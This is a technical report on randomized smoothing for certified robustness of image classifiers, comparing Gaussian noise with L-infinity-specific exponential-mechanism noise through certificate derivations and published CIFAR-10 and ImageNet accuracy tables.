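# Gaussian noise versus L-infinity-specific noise in randomized smoothing

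## How random noise yields a guarantee, and how Gaussian noise covers L-infinity attacks

Randomized smoothing builds image classifiers whose answers provably stay the same when someone alters the image slightly. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs an ordinary neural network on each copy, and returns the most common class. The noise is usually Gaussian, drawn independently from a bell curve for each number in the image, and it gives a guarantee against changes that are small in Euclidean distance. Much of the research on attacks instead concerns L-infinity attacks, which can change every pixel at once, but each by only a little. In most published comparisons, noise designed for these attacks protected against them less well than Gaussian noise did, contrary to what many researchers expected, though one prominent paper reports that it protected better. Judging these comparisons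 requires understanding the Euclidean guarantee and how it carries over to L-infinity attacks.

### Attacks, norms and proofs

Altering an image in a way no viewer would notice can change a trained network's output. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the standard illustration, in which faint noise on a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon. Formally, an input x′ is an adversarial example for a classifier f at the input x when x′ lies within a small distance of x and f(x′) differs from f(x). The definition does not specify which distance to use.

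The change to an input is a list of d numbers, one per coordinate. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, has d = 150,528 at the usual resolution of 224 × 224. The L1 norm of a change is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry.

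The L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms of the same change can differ greatly. Shifting every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 (two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255) produces a change with L-infinity norm 0.0078, L2 norm 0.43 and L1 norm 24. If a single coordinate changes by 0.43 instead, all three norms equal 0.43. An attacker with an L-infinity limit cannot concentrate the change on a few pixels, but can change every pixel by the full limit.

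An L-infinity attack of radius r changes each coordinate by at most r. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) calls this the most standard threat model for adversarial examples and says that radii of 8 and 16 brightness steps have drawn the most attention in computer vision.

Many defences against such attacks are empirical. The best known is adversarial training, which searches for a damaging perturbation of each training image and trains the network on the result. The search only approximates the worst case, so the training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). A network that survives every known attack may still fail against a stronger one, as most empirical defences in the literature later did, according to *Provably Robust Deep Learning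 via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019).

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius can change the answer, including perturbations nobody has thought of yet. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being able to prove how robust a model is do not imply each other. A network may resist every attack even though no one can prove that it does. A linear classifier has an exact formula for the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

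A wrong prediction can also be certified, because a certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable. The usual score is therefore certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

Exact verification of the common kinds of neural network is NP-complete, which in practice rules it out for large ones. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty because it does not analyse the network.

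### The certificate of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter

The ordinary network is called the base classifier, and the noise is drawn from the smoothing distribution. For an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to return on x plus noise. Rho is the probability that the base classifier returns the correct class under this noise. If rho exceeds one half, the smoothed classifier is correct.

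Intuitively, moving the image a little moves the whole cloud of noisy copies a little, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The share of the cloud that lands in any one class therefore cannot change much, however erratic the network is. The remaining question is how far the image can move before the correct class could lose its majority.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the exact certified radius for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Earlier proofs by other groups had given radii that were too small. The paper's procedure for one image is as follows.

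1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the guess.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the guessed class comes up.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on the probability of the guessed class, by the Clopper-Pearson method for binomial data. With 99.9% confidence the true probability is at least this large.
4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the class and a certified radius computed from the bound.

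The bound is needed because nobody can compute rho exactly for a deep network. When the sample is large, using the bound shrinks the radius only slightly. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies go to the guessed class, the lower bound is about 0.989, and the radius is under 2% smaller than it would be with 0.99. But a large sample takes time to classify. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card of the time. The guarantee is also probabilistic, with a chance of up to 0.1% that a returned radius is wrong.

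The radius in the last step comes from a worst-case argument. We know only that the base classifier returns the correct class with probability rho when Gaussian noise is added to x. For a fixed perturbation δ, we therefore look among all base classifiers that fit this description for the one that is least likely to return the correct class when the same noise is added to x + δ.

The region where the classifier answers correctly must hold a share rho of the old cloud, and in the worst case it holds as little of the new cloud as possible. The worst-case region therefore consists of the points where the ratio of the new density to the old is lowest. At a point z, this ratio is exp(δ·z/sigma² + constant), where sigma is the noise level, so it depends only on how far z lies along the direction of δ. The region is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular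 to δ. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which statisticians have used since 1933 to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

For a half-space the rest is one-dimensional. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (the share of a bell curve lying to the left of a given point) and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary sits Φ⁻¹(rho) standard deviations beyond x. Moving the centre toward it by the length of δ uses up ‖δ‖/sigma of those standard deviations, so the correct class keeps probability

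Φ( Φ⁻¹(rho) − ‖δ‖/sigma ).

This exceeds one half as long as the L2 length of δ stays below

R = sigma × Φ⁻¹(rho).

That is the certified L2 radius. The full theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up class, but the procedure above assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival, which is close to what happens in practice. Salman and colleagues later gave a shorter proof of the same formula by showing that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability falls by at most 1/sigma for each unit of L2 distance.

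In practice, the number of samples limits the radius the formula can certify. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 noisy copies to the same class, the confidence bound on rho only reaches about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8 sigma.

No formula can certify a larger radius from rho alone, because for every perturbation longer than R, the half-space classifier above has the stated rho and changes its smoothed answer. This report uses "probability-only certificate" for a guarantee of this type, which is computed from class probabilities under a single noise distribution and holds for every possible base classifier. Such a certificate can be far too cautious for a particular network. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version never changes its answer anywhere, even though the certified radius at one input is arbitrarily close to zero. Real networks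 show a milder version of this gap. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found adversarial examples for 17% of the certified images within 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53% within twice the radius. The true size of the gap is unknown, because an adversarial example may exist even where an attack fails to find one.

### Dividing by the square root of d

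All this concerns L2. To cover L-infinity attacks, Salman and colleagues use a containment argument that they themselves describe as naive. The longest L-infinity perturbation of radius r, in the Euclidean sense, changes every coordinate by the full r. Its L2 length is r√d. So a classifier that is safe against all L2 perturbations up to R is safe against all L-infinity perturbations up to

r = R/√d = sigma × Φ⁻¹(rho)/√d.

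The L-infinity ball is a cube, and this one is the largest that fits inside the L2 ball. Its corners touch the sphere.

The square root of d is about 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and about 388 for ImageNet, so the requirements rise quickly. The table gives the L2 radius needed to cover each attack and the rho that the base classifier must reach to guarantee that radius at three common noise levels. "Out of reach" means that the required rho exceeds 0.99993, the highest value that 100,000 samples can establish.

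| Attack | L2 radius needed | rho at sigma = 0.25 | rho at sigma = 0.5 | rho at sigma = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.959 | 0.808 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 | out of reach | 0.99975 | 0.959 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 3.04 | out of reach | out of reach | 0.9988 |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 12.17 | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach |

The conversion looks wasteful because an L2 ball of radius 1 also includes changing one coordinate from black to full brightness, which an L-infinity attacker limited to a few brightness steps per coordinate could not do. One might hope that a proof aimed only at the cube would certify a larger cube for the same Gaussian noise.

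It cannot, at least not from rho alone. Take the corner direction, in which every coordinate changes by the same amount, and a base classifier whose decision depends only on the sum of all the coordinates. Let it return the correct class whenever the noise coordinates sum to at most some threshold s. The sum of d independent Gaussian draws is itself Gaussian with standard deviation sigma√d, so setting s = sigma√d × Φ⁻¹(rho) gives the correct class probability exactly rho. Now let the attacker add r to every coordinate. The sum moves by rd, and the correct class loses its majority once rd exceeds s, which happens at

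r = sigma × Φ⁻¹(rho)/√d.

This is the same radius as before, so the division by the square root of d is tight for Gaussian noise. No larger L-infinity radius can be certified from the class probabilities alone. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, use the same half-space and shift to study other kinds of noise, since the sum of many independent draws tends toward a Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual draws.

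The argument depends on a base classifier that judges images by their total brightness. Such a network would classify animals and vehicles poorly, but the certificate must hold for every base classifier, including this one.

Larger images can have the same L-infinity radius as smaller ones despite the square root of d because, as Cohen and colleagues show, they can tolerate more noise. If an image's height and width double, sigma doubles, and the base classifier first averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels, the averaging halves the noise back to its original level. The network then receives the same input as at the lower resolution, so rho is unchanged and the L2 radius doubles. The square root of d also doubles, so the L-infinity radius stays the same. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the square root of d grows by a factor of seven, so a noise level of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 would correspond to 3.5 on ImageNet.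 The ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues used at most 1.0. Much of ImageNet's difficulty at L-infinity depends on whether a network can distinguish a thousand classes at a noise level of 3.5.

### Why noises must be compared at equal sigma

R is proportional to sigma, and the same scaling holds for any other noise, so doubling the width of the distribution while keeping rho fixed doubles every radius. Widening any noise distribution can therefore make it look better than any other. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that with arbitrarily wide noise, the smoothed classifier gives roughly the same answer everywhere, which makes it perfectly robust but useless.

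A fair comparison has to use the same amount of noise for each distribution, which Yang and colleagues measure as the root mean square noise per coordinate. Sigma denotes this value for every distribution, and for the Gaussian it equals the standard deviation. The scale parameters in other distributions' formulas mean different things and need converting first. Uniform noise between −λ and λ has sigma = λ/√3, so a sigma of 0.5 corresponds to draws between about −0.87 and 0.87. For Laplace noise, whose density falls off as exp(−|x|/λ), the same sigma corresponds to λ of about 0.35.

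At equal sigma, two quantities decide the certified accuracy:

- the radius that a given rho earns, which is pure mathematics and depends only on the smoothing distribution and the norm
- the rho that a trained network actually reaches under that noise, which only an experiment can settle

A noise can do well on one and badly on the other. The Gaussian shows the tension when only its strength varies. These are the certified accuracies of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where the column for radius 0 is plain accuracy:

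| sigma | L2 radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

Raising sigma from 0.5 to 1.0 doubles the radius at every rho. But the extra noise hides so much of the image that rho falls, and at small radii this loss outweighs the gain. The two noise levels give equal accuracy at a radius of about 1.0. Yang and colleagues therefore train networks at a range of noise levels for each distribution and report the best accuracy at each radius.

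Equal sigma does not guarantee equal rho. Two noises of the same average strength could hide different features of an image, and a network might learn to handle one more easily than the other. On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues found that at fixed sigma, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on rho within one family of noises that includes the Gaussian and Laplace distributions. This supports the convention for that family, so differences in certified accuracy there should come mostly from the radius formula. The finding does not establish whether the convention holds for very different kinds of noise.

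Radius formulas are easier to compare when every distribution's radius is computed in the same setting. The reference setting here is d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, with sigma = 0.5 and rho = 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, the Gaussian's L2 radius is 1.163, and its L-infinity radius is 1.163/55.4, or about 0.0210, which is 5.4/255 in brightness steps. With the same noise, the L-infinity radius is 0.6/255 at rho = 0.6, 2.9/255 at rho = 0.9 and 7.1/255 at rho = 0.999. A full comparison needs several values of rho, because another distribution's radius could be larger than the Gaussian's on easy images, where rho is high, and smaller on hard ones.

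### The conjecture of 2019

Cohen and colleagues showed that Gaussian smoothing provably protects against a set of perturbations that is exactly an L2 ball. They took this as a sign that Gaussian noise naturally suits the L2 norm, and suspected that other noise distributions "may lead to similarly natural robustness guarantees for other perturbation sets", including balls in other norms, but they named no candidate distributions. Blum and colleagues treat the remark as an open problem, and according to Yang and colleagues, many people expected the success of Gaussian smoothing in L2 to extend to L-infinity.

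It was reasonable to expect that noise with cubic level sets (sets of noise vectors with equal probability density) would suit L-infinity attacks. Gaussian noise has spherical level sets, and its guarantee covers an L2 ball. Laplace noise has level sets in the shape of the L1 ball, and it soon gave a guarantee for L1 attacks.

*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists several later theorems showing that the L-infinity radius any noise can certify shrinks as the dimension d grows. These theorems limit only how the radius scales with d, so they don't rule out constant-factor improvements, and a noise that certified even twice the Gaussian's radius on CIFAR-10 would be worth having. To improve on the Gaussian in the reference setting, a noise would have to certify a radius above 0.0210 without making the images harder to classify.

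## Gaussian smoothing in practice: what it certifies and withstands at L-infinity radii

The certified accuracy that alternatives to Gaussian noise must beat depends heavily on how the base classifier is trained. The CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues certified 43% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 10% at 1.75. L-infinity radii of 2/255 and 8/255 require L2 radii of 0.435 and 1.74, so these classifiers certified roughly half of the images at the smaller L-infinity radius and a tenth at the larger. Later in 2019, Salman and colleagues raised both figures considerably by training a better base classifier while keeping the same certificate.

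### Adversarial training against the smoothed classifier

Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on images with Gaussian noise added. Salman and colleagues first replaced each training image with an adversarial example for the smoothed classifier, and then added the noise. Finding such examples takes some care.

Let F(z) be the probability that the network's output layer assigns to the correct class at the point z. For a training image x, the attacker looks for the image x′ within L2 distance ε of x that maximises

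−log E[ F(x′ + noise) ],

where E is the average over the Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues had suggested a similar-looking objective, E[ −log F(x′ + noise) ], which averages the logarithms instead of the probabilities, and found that attacks based on it did not work well.

The order of averaging and taking logarithms matters. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on each of two noisy copies. An attacker could lower the probability to 0.0001 on one copy or to 0.3 on both. The second attack hurts the smoothed classifier more, since the average probability falls to 0.3 instead of 0.45. But the average of the negative logarithms is higher for the first attack, at 4.7 versus 1.2. The negative logarithm of the average is correctly higher for the second attack, at 1.2 versus 0.8.

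Nobody can compute the average over all noise exactly, so the training procedure estimates it from a few samples:

1. Draw between one and eight noise vectors for the training image.
2. Starting from the clean image, take a few steps (two to ten on CIFAR-10) that increase the estimated loss, staying within L2 distance ε. Use the same noise vectors at every step, which seems to stabilise the attack.
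3. Add those noise vectors to the resulting image, and train the network to classify these noisy copies correctly.

Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier, led to noticeably lower certified accuracy after smoothing. With the new method, the noisy copies agree more often. A classifier abstains during certification when no class has a provable majority, and Salman and colleagues report in their appendix that the abstention rate for the best classifiers at an L2 radius of 1.0 fell from 29.5% of CIFAR-10 images to 5.8%.

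Nothing in this procedure is specific to L-infinity. The training attacks were L2 attacks, and the L-infinity guarantee came from dividing the certified L2 radius by the square root of d. Even so, the result was the best of its time at 2/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Method, as of 2019 | Guarantee | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, Gaussian smoothing | probabilistic | 68.2% | 86.2% |
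| Carmon and colleagues, Gaussian smoothing | probabilistic | 63.8% | 80.7% |
| Wong and Kolter, ensemble | deterministic | 63.6% | 64.1% |
| Wong and Kolter, single network | deterministic | 53.9% | 68.3% |
| Interval bound propagation | deterministic | 50.0% | 70.2% |

The last three rows come from methods that add no noise and compute bounds on the network's outputs over the whole L-infinity ball. Although these methods were built for L-infinity attacks, an L2 guarantee converted to L-infinity did better.

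But part of the margin came from extra data. The 68.2% is from the best of all the models that Salman and colleagues trained, and some of those were pre-trained on ImageNet or learned from 500,000 additional unlabelled images. Carmon and colleagues used the same unlabelled images. Without extra data, the best certified accuracies were 73% at an L2 radius of 0.25 and 58% at 0.5. Interpolating between them gives about 62% at the required radius of 0.435, close to the Wong and Kolter ensemble. The same interpolation gives about 68% for the models with extra data, so the 62% estimate is probably about right. With or without extra data, the smoothed classifiers had much higher plain accuracy than the ensemble.

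Results were already worse at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, which an L2 radius of 1.75 covers on CIFAR-10. The best smoothed classifiers certified 24% of images at that L2 radius, or 25% with extra data, compared with 10% for Cohen and colleagues.

On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues report 38.2% certified accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 1/255, compared with 28.6% for the networks of Cohen and colleagues. Standard accuracy was 54.6% and 57.2%, respectively. These figures come from 500 test images, so sampling error alone is about two percentage points. At 2/255, which requires an L2 radius of 3.04, certified accuracy was about 20%. At 8/255 it was zero, because that radius is too large to certify at the noise levels used.

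### Smoothing since 2019

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), which studies noise whose strength differs between pixels, compares its L-infinity results with only two baselines because few earlier studies cover that norm. Most work on Gaussian smoothing reports L2 radii, which readers can convert to L-infinity radii themselves.

Later designs do not always improve on the results of 2019. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.75 and 12.5% at 2.0, which convert to L-infinity radii of 3.5/255 and 9.2/255. Salman and colleagues had reached 48% and 18% at the same radii without extra data. The comparison slightly favors Salman and colleagues, because they picked the best model for each radius, whereas the 2026 figures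 are for one noise level.

Diffusion models can also raise rho. These image generators learn to remove Gaussian noise, so they can clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, so the certificate applies unchanged. This gives Gaussian noise a practical advantage, since a ready-made denoiser for another kind of noise may not exist. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that diffusion-based pipelines still certify more ImageNet images than its own method does, but require 9 to 12 times as much computation.

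A denoiser can raise rho, but it does not change the radius certified for a given rho. On ImageNet, no denoiser can therefore provide a guarantee at a radius of 8/255 at the usual noise levels.

### Certification without noise

Methods without noise have improved a great deal since 2019, and they now fall into two main groups.

The first group is bound-based certified training, whose basic tool is interval bound propagation. Every pixel starts as an interval, from its value minus r to its value plus r, and each layer turns the intervals it receives into intervals for its outputs. If the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, no attack of radius r can succeed. The intervals are loose because the method ignores how the values depend on each other, and they widen with every layer. Training on them alone gives networks that are easy to certify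 but not very accurate.

Newer methods therefore mix the interval loss with a loss on adversarial examples. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which starts from an adversarially trained teacher network. A student network is trained on attacked images to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives for the clean ones. A second term in the loss keeps the student's interval bounds tight. After training, a separate verifier proves robustness image by image, using tighter bounds than intervals and splitting hard cases into smaller ones. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist a few months earlier. CC-Dist also uses a teacher, but trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities.

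The second group consists of L-infinity Lipschitz networks. A network is Lipschitz with constant L, for this norm, if changing every pixel by at most r changes each class score by at most L × r. The leading score can then fall by L × r while a competitor rises by the same amount, so the answer is safe up to

r = (leading score − second score) / (2L).

This is the L-infinity case of a formula that Brau and colleagues give for all norms. It requires only one run of the network and does not contain d. It is hard to build a network that has a small, known L and still classifies well. SortNet, the most successful design for L-infinity, does this with units that sort their inputs and take a weighted sum, using weights whose absolute values add up to at most one.

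The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The figures for AD-CERT, SortNet and plain interval training come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues, and those for CC-Dist are averages over six training runs.

| Method | Guarantee | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, with extra data | probabilistic | 68.2% | 25% |
| Salman and colleagues, without extra data | probabilistic | about 62% | 24% |
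| AD-CERT | deterministic | 65.1% | 35.8% |
| CC-Dist | deterministic | 64.4% | 35.1% |
| Interval training alone | deterministic | 56.0% | 35.3% |
| SortNet | deterministic | 56.9% | 40.4% |

The interval method certified 50.0% at 2/255 in the 2019 comparison and certifies 56.0% here, so some of Gaussian smoothing's early lead came from its rivals' immature training methods. Smoothing's 2019 result of 68.2% at 2/255 is still higher than every deterministic figure in the table, but it depends on extra data and a much deeper network (110 layers, against seven for AD-CERT and CC-Dist). With only the standard training set, AD-CERT is probably ahead. Extra data might also help the deterministic methods, since De Palma notes that Lipschitz networks benefit from additional generated images.

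At 8/255 no such adjustment is needed. SortNet certifies 40.4% of the images and smoothing about 25%.

A deterministic certificate always holds, whereas each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that means at most ten expected errors, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy, which hardly affects the table. The risk matters more to someone who relies on a single prediction, and reducing it requires more samples or a smaller certified radius.

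In exchange, smoothing works with almost any network. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that bound-based methods require substantial changes to training, restrict the architecture, and need computing time and memory that grow with model size. These limits show on larger images. The hardest data set De Palma tests is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, where CC-Dist certifies 14.1% at 1/255. Seven years earlier, smoothing reached 38.2% at 1/255 on full-size ImageNet with a 50-layer network, though the two tasks are not directly comparable.

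Lipschitz networks have started to close the gap in scale, at least for L2. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained L2 Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. To cover L-infinity attacks, their L2 radius would have to be divided by the square root of d, as with Gaussian smoothing, so a radius of 1 would shrink to less than 0.7/255.

### Why the order changes with the radius

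At 2/255, smoothing can use light noise. With sigma = 0.25, the base classifier needs a rho of 0.959, and networks still classify most images correctly at that noise level. The base classifier can also be any network, so deeper architectures and extra data help directly. SortNet, by contrast, constrains every layer, which lowers its accuracy even without an attack. When trained for 2/255, it classifies 67.7% of clean images correctly, a smaller share than the best smoothed classifier certifies.

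At 8/255 the required L2 radius is four times as large. With sigma at 0.5, a network can reach it only if fewer than 25 of the 100,000 noisy copies are misclassified. Raising sigma to 1.0 allows more errors, but the networks of Cohen and colleagues had a plain accuracy of only 47% at that level. To match SortNet's 40.4%, such a network would have to certify nearly every image it classifies correctly.

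Adversarial training does not remove this conflict. In the appendix tables of Salman and colleagues, one network with sigma = 0.5, trained against strong attacks (ε = 2.0), certifies 24% at an L2 radius of 1.75 and has a plain accuracy of 47%. The best model at 2/255 had a plain accuracy of 86.2%, so preparing for the larger radius lowers plain accuracy by almost 40 percentage points.

SortNet loses much less, with plain accuracy falling from 67.7% to 54.8% and certified accuracy from 56.9% to 40.4% between the versions trained for 2/255 and 8/255. AD-CERT's loss is in between. Its plain accuracy falls from 79.2% to 53.7% because wider starting intervals give looser bounds, and training must sacrifice more accuracy to keep the bounds useful. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks, the standard kind that both AD-CERT and CC-Dist train, have a fundamental limitation at the larger radius, although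 nobody has proved this for these training methods.

### What smoothed classifiers withstand

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack. The classifier may also resist many attacks that its certificate does not cover, and researchers usually test this by attacking it.

The attack has to target the smoothed classifier, or it will make the defence look stronger than it is. Salman and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues using the loss from their own training method, averaged over several noise vectors at each step. With one noise vector per step, the attack was weaker than one on the base classifier. Adding noise vectors, up to about 128, strengthened the attack and narrowed the gap between measured and certified accuracy.

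They ran these attacks within L2 balls. The older classifiers kept less accuracy under attack than the newer ones could certify, which gives a rough bracket for the older ones:

| L2 radius | Equivalent L-infinity radius | Certified accuracy, Cohen and colleagues | Accuracy under L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 43% | between 43% and 58% |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 22% | between 22% and 38% |
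| 1.75 | 8.1/255 | 10% | between 10% and 24% |

So for L2 attacks, the measured accuracy exceeds the certified accuracy by at most about 15 percentage points. The true gap may be smaller, because an attack can miss adversarial examples.

The gap arises because the certificate must hold for every base classifier with the given rho, and the worst one is a half-space. A trained network has curved boundaries, and its smoothed probability usually falls more slowly than the half-space's as the image moves. If Φ⁻¹ of that probability fell at half the worst-case rate, the true radius would be twice the certified one. Cohen and colleagues' attacks on ImageNet suggest that the true radius is at most twice the certified one for at least half of the certified images.

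The certificate is looser against L-infinity attacks than against L2 attacks, because a perfect L-infinity attacker can never do more damage than a perfect L2 attacker with the matching limit, and can usually do less. The converted certificate is tight only for a half-space in which every pixel value has the same influence on the decision, like the classifier that classifies images by total brightness.

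The effect is easy to calculate for a half-space whose pixels have unequal influence. Let w be the direction perpendicular to the boundary, scaled to an L2 length of 1, and let R be the certified L2 radius. The best L-infinity attack changes every coordinate by r, each in whichever direction does more harm, and this moves the image a distance r × ‖w‖₁ toward the boundary, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of w. The true L-infinity radius is therefore

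R / ‖w‖₁.

The L1 norm reaches its maximum, the square root of d, only when all entries of w have the same magnitude. If the entries are distributed like draws from a Gaussian, the norm is about 0.8 times that maximum, and the true radius exceeds the certified one by 25%, which in the reference setting means 6.7/255 instead of 5.4/255. If only a tenth of the coordinates matter, all equally, the true radius is 3.2 times the certified one, or about 17/255. Photographs contain backgrounds and other regions that matter little to the class, so the true radius probably exceeds the certified one in trained networks too. The size of the gap depends on the network and cannot be determined from rho.

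Networks without noise can have a much larger gap or almost none, depending on their training. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher for 2/255 kept 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. A verifier given up to ten minutes per image could prove only 1.2% of the first 500 test images both correct and robust. The other images may well be safe, but the verifier could not decide in time. In smoothing, by contrast, more computing time cannot get past the limit once rho is known precisely.

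Certified training nearly closes the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, but it produces a less accurate model. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT has 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. Its teacher, which has no useful certificate, had 42.0% accuracy under the same attacks and a plain accuracy of 73.6%, about 20 points higher than AD-CERT's.

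## Noise built from the L-infinity norm: the exponential mechanism

The Gaussian loses most of its guarantee at L-infinity radii to the division by the square root of d. Noise built from the L-infinity norm itself might avoid that division. The Gaussian's density at a noise vector z depends only on the vector's Euclidean length, and is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2 sigma²)). Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, put the other norm in its place and studied noise with density proportional to

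exp(−‖z‖∞/λ),

where ‖z‖∞ is the size of the largest coordinate and λ sets the width. They call it the exponential mechanism, a term from differential privacy, the field that protects people in databases by adding noise to published statistics. The level sets of this noise are cubes, like the L-infinity ball.

### A certificate without d

The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. An attacker who changes each coordinate by at most r can change the size of the largest coordinate by at most r. The density at any point therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(r/λ), and so does the probability of any region. Together the wrong classes start with probability 1 − rho. They cannot reach one half as long as exp(r/λ) × (1 − rho) stays below one half, which gives a certified L-infinity radius of

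λ × log(1/(2(1 − rho))),

with the natural logarithm. At rho = 0.99 this is 3.9λ. Yang and colleagues reach the same formula by a more general method.

The formula does not contain d. The same formula holds for Laplace noise, whose density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/λ), against L1 attacks. In that case, the guarantee at fixed sigma does not shrink as images grow.

### Where the dimension returns

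The trouble is that λ is not the noise level. The probability that the largest coordinate has size close to R depends on the density at that distance and on how much volume lies there. The density falls as exp(−R/λ), but the volume of a thin cubic shell grows as R to the power d − 1. In high dimensions the volume grows extremely fast. With d = 3,072, the outermost 0.1% of a cube's width holds 95% of its volume. Most noise vectors therefore lie far from the centre, at the distance where the falling density finally offsets the growing volume. Zheng and colleagues show that the size of the largest coordinate follows a gamma distribution, with mean

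E‖z‖∞ = dλ.

The same calculation works for any norm in the exponent, so the norm of the noise vector always averages dλ, but the size of a single coordinate depends on which norm is used. An L1 norm of dλ is a sum over d coordinates, so the average coordinate has size λ, and Laplace noise keeps its dimension-free guarantee. An L-infinity norm of dλ is the size of the largest coordinate, and the others spread evenly between −dλ and dλ. On a CIFAR-10 image, nearly all of them are hundreds of times larger than λ in magnitude.

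Values spread evenly over such a range have a root mean square of dλ/√3. To hold sigma fixed, λ must therefore shrink as

λ ≈ √3 × sigma/d.

In the reference setting, the exact conversion by Yang and colleagues gives λ = 0.00028. Multiplying by 3.9 gives a certified radius of 0.0011 (0.28/255), 19 times smaller than the Gaussian's 0.0210. The largest coordinate of the noise is about 0.87 and varies by only 2% between draws, so the noise is almost the same as independent uniform noise between −0.87 and 0.87.

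The gap depends on rho, but it stays large at every value that sampling can establish:

| rho | Exponential mechanism | Gaussian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.016/255 | 0.58/255 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 0.12/255 | 2.9/255 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 0.28/255 | 5.4/255 | 19 |
| 0.999 | 0.45/255 | 7.1/255 | 16 |
| 0.99993 | 0.64/255 | 8.8/255 | 14 |

The ratio falls because the logarithm grows faster than Φ⁻¹ as rho approaches 1. In principle the exponential mechanism overtakes the Gaussian, but only on images so easy that the error probability 1 − rho is below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

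The smallest possible change to a pixel value in an ordinary image file is one brightness step, or 1/255. At sigma = 0.5, every radius in the exponential mechanism's column is smaller than that, so the guarantee covers no altered image file. Reaching a radius of 2/255 at rho = 0.99 would require a sigma of 3.6, far more than the whole range from black to full brightness, compared with 0.19 for the Gaussian.

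The gap widens with larger images because the exponential mechanism's radius shrinks as 1/d, while the Gaussian's shrinks only as 1/√d. On ImageNet at rho = 0.99, the Gaussian's radius is 133 times as large.

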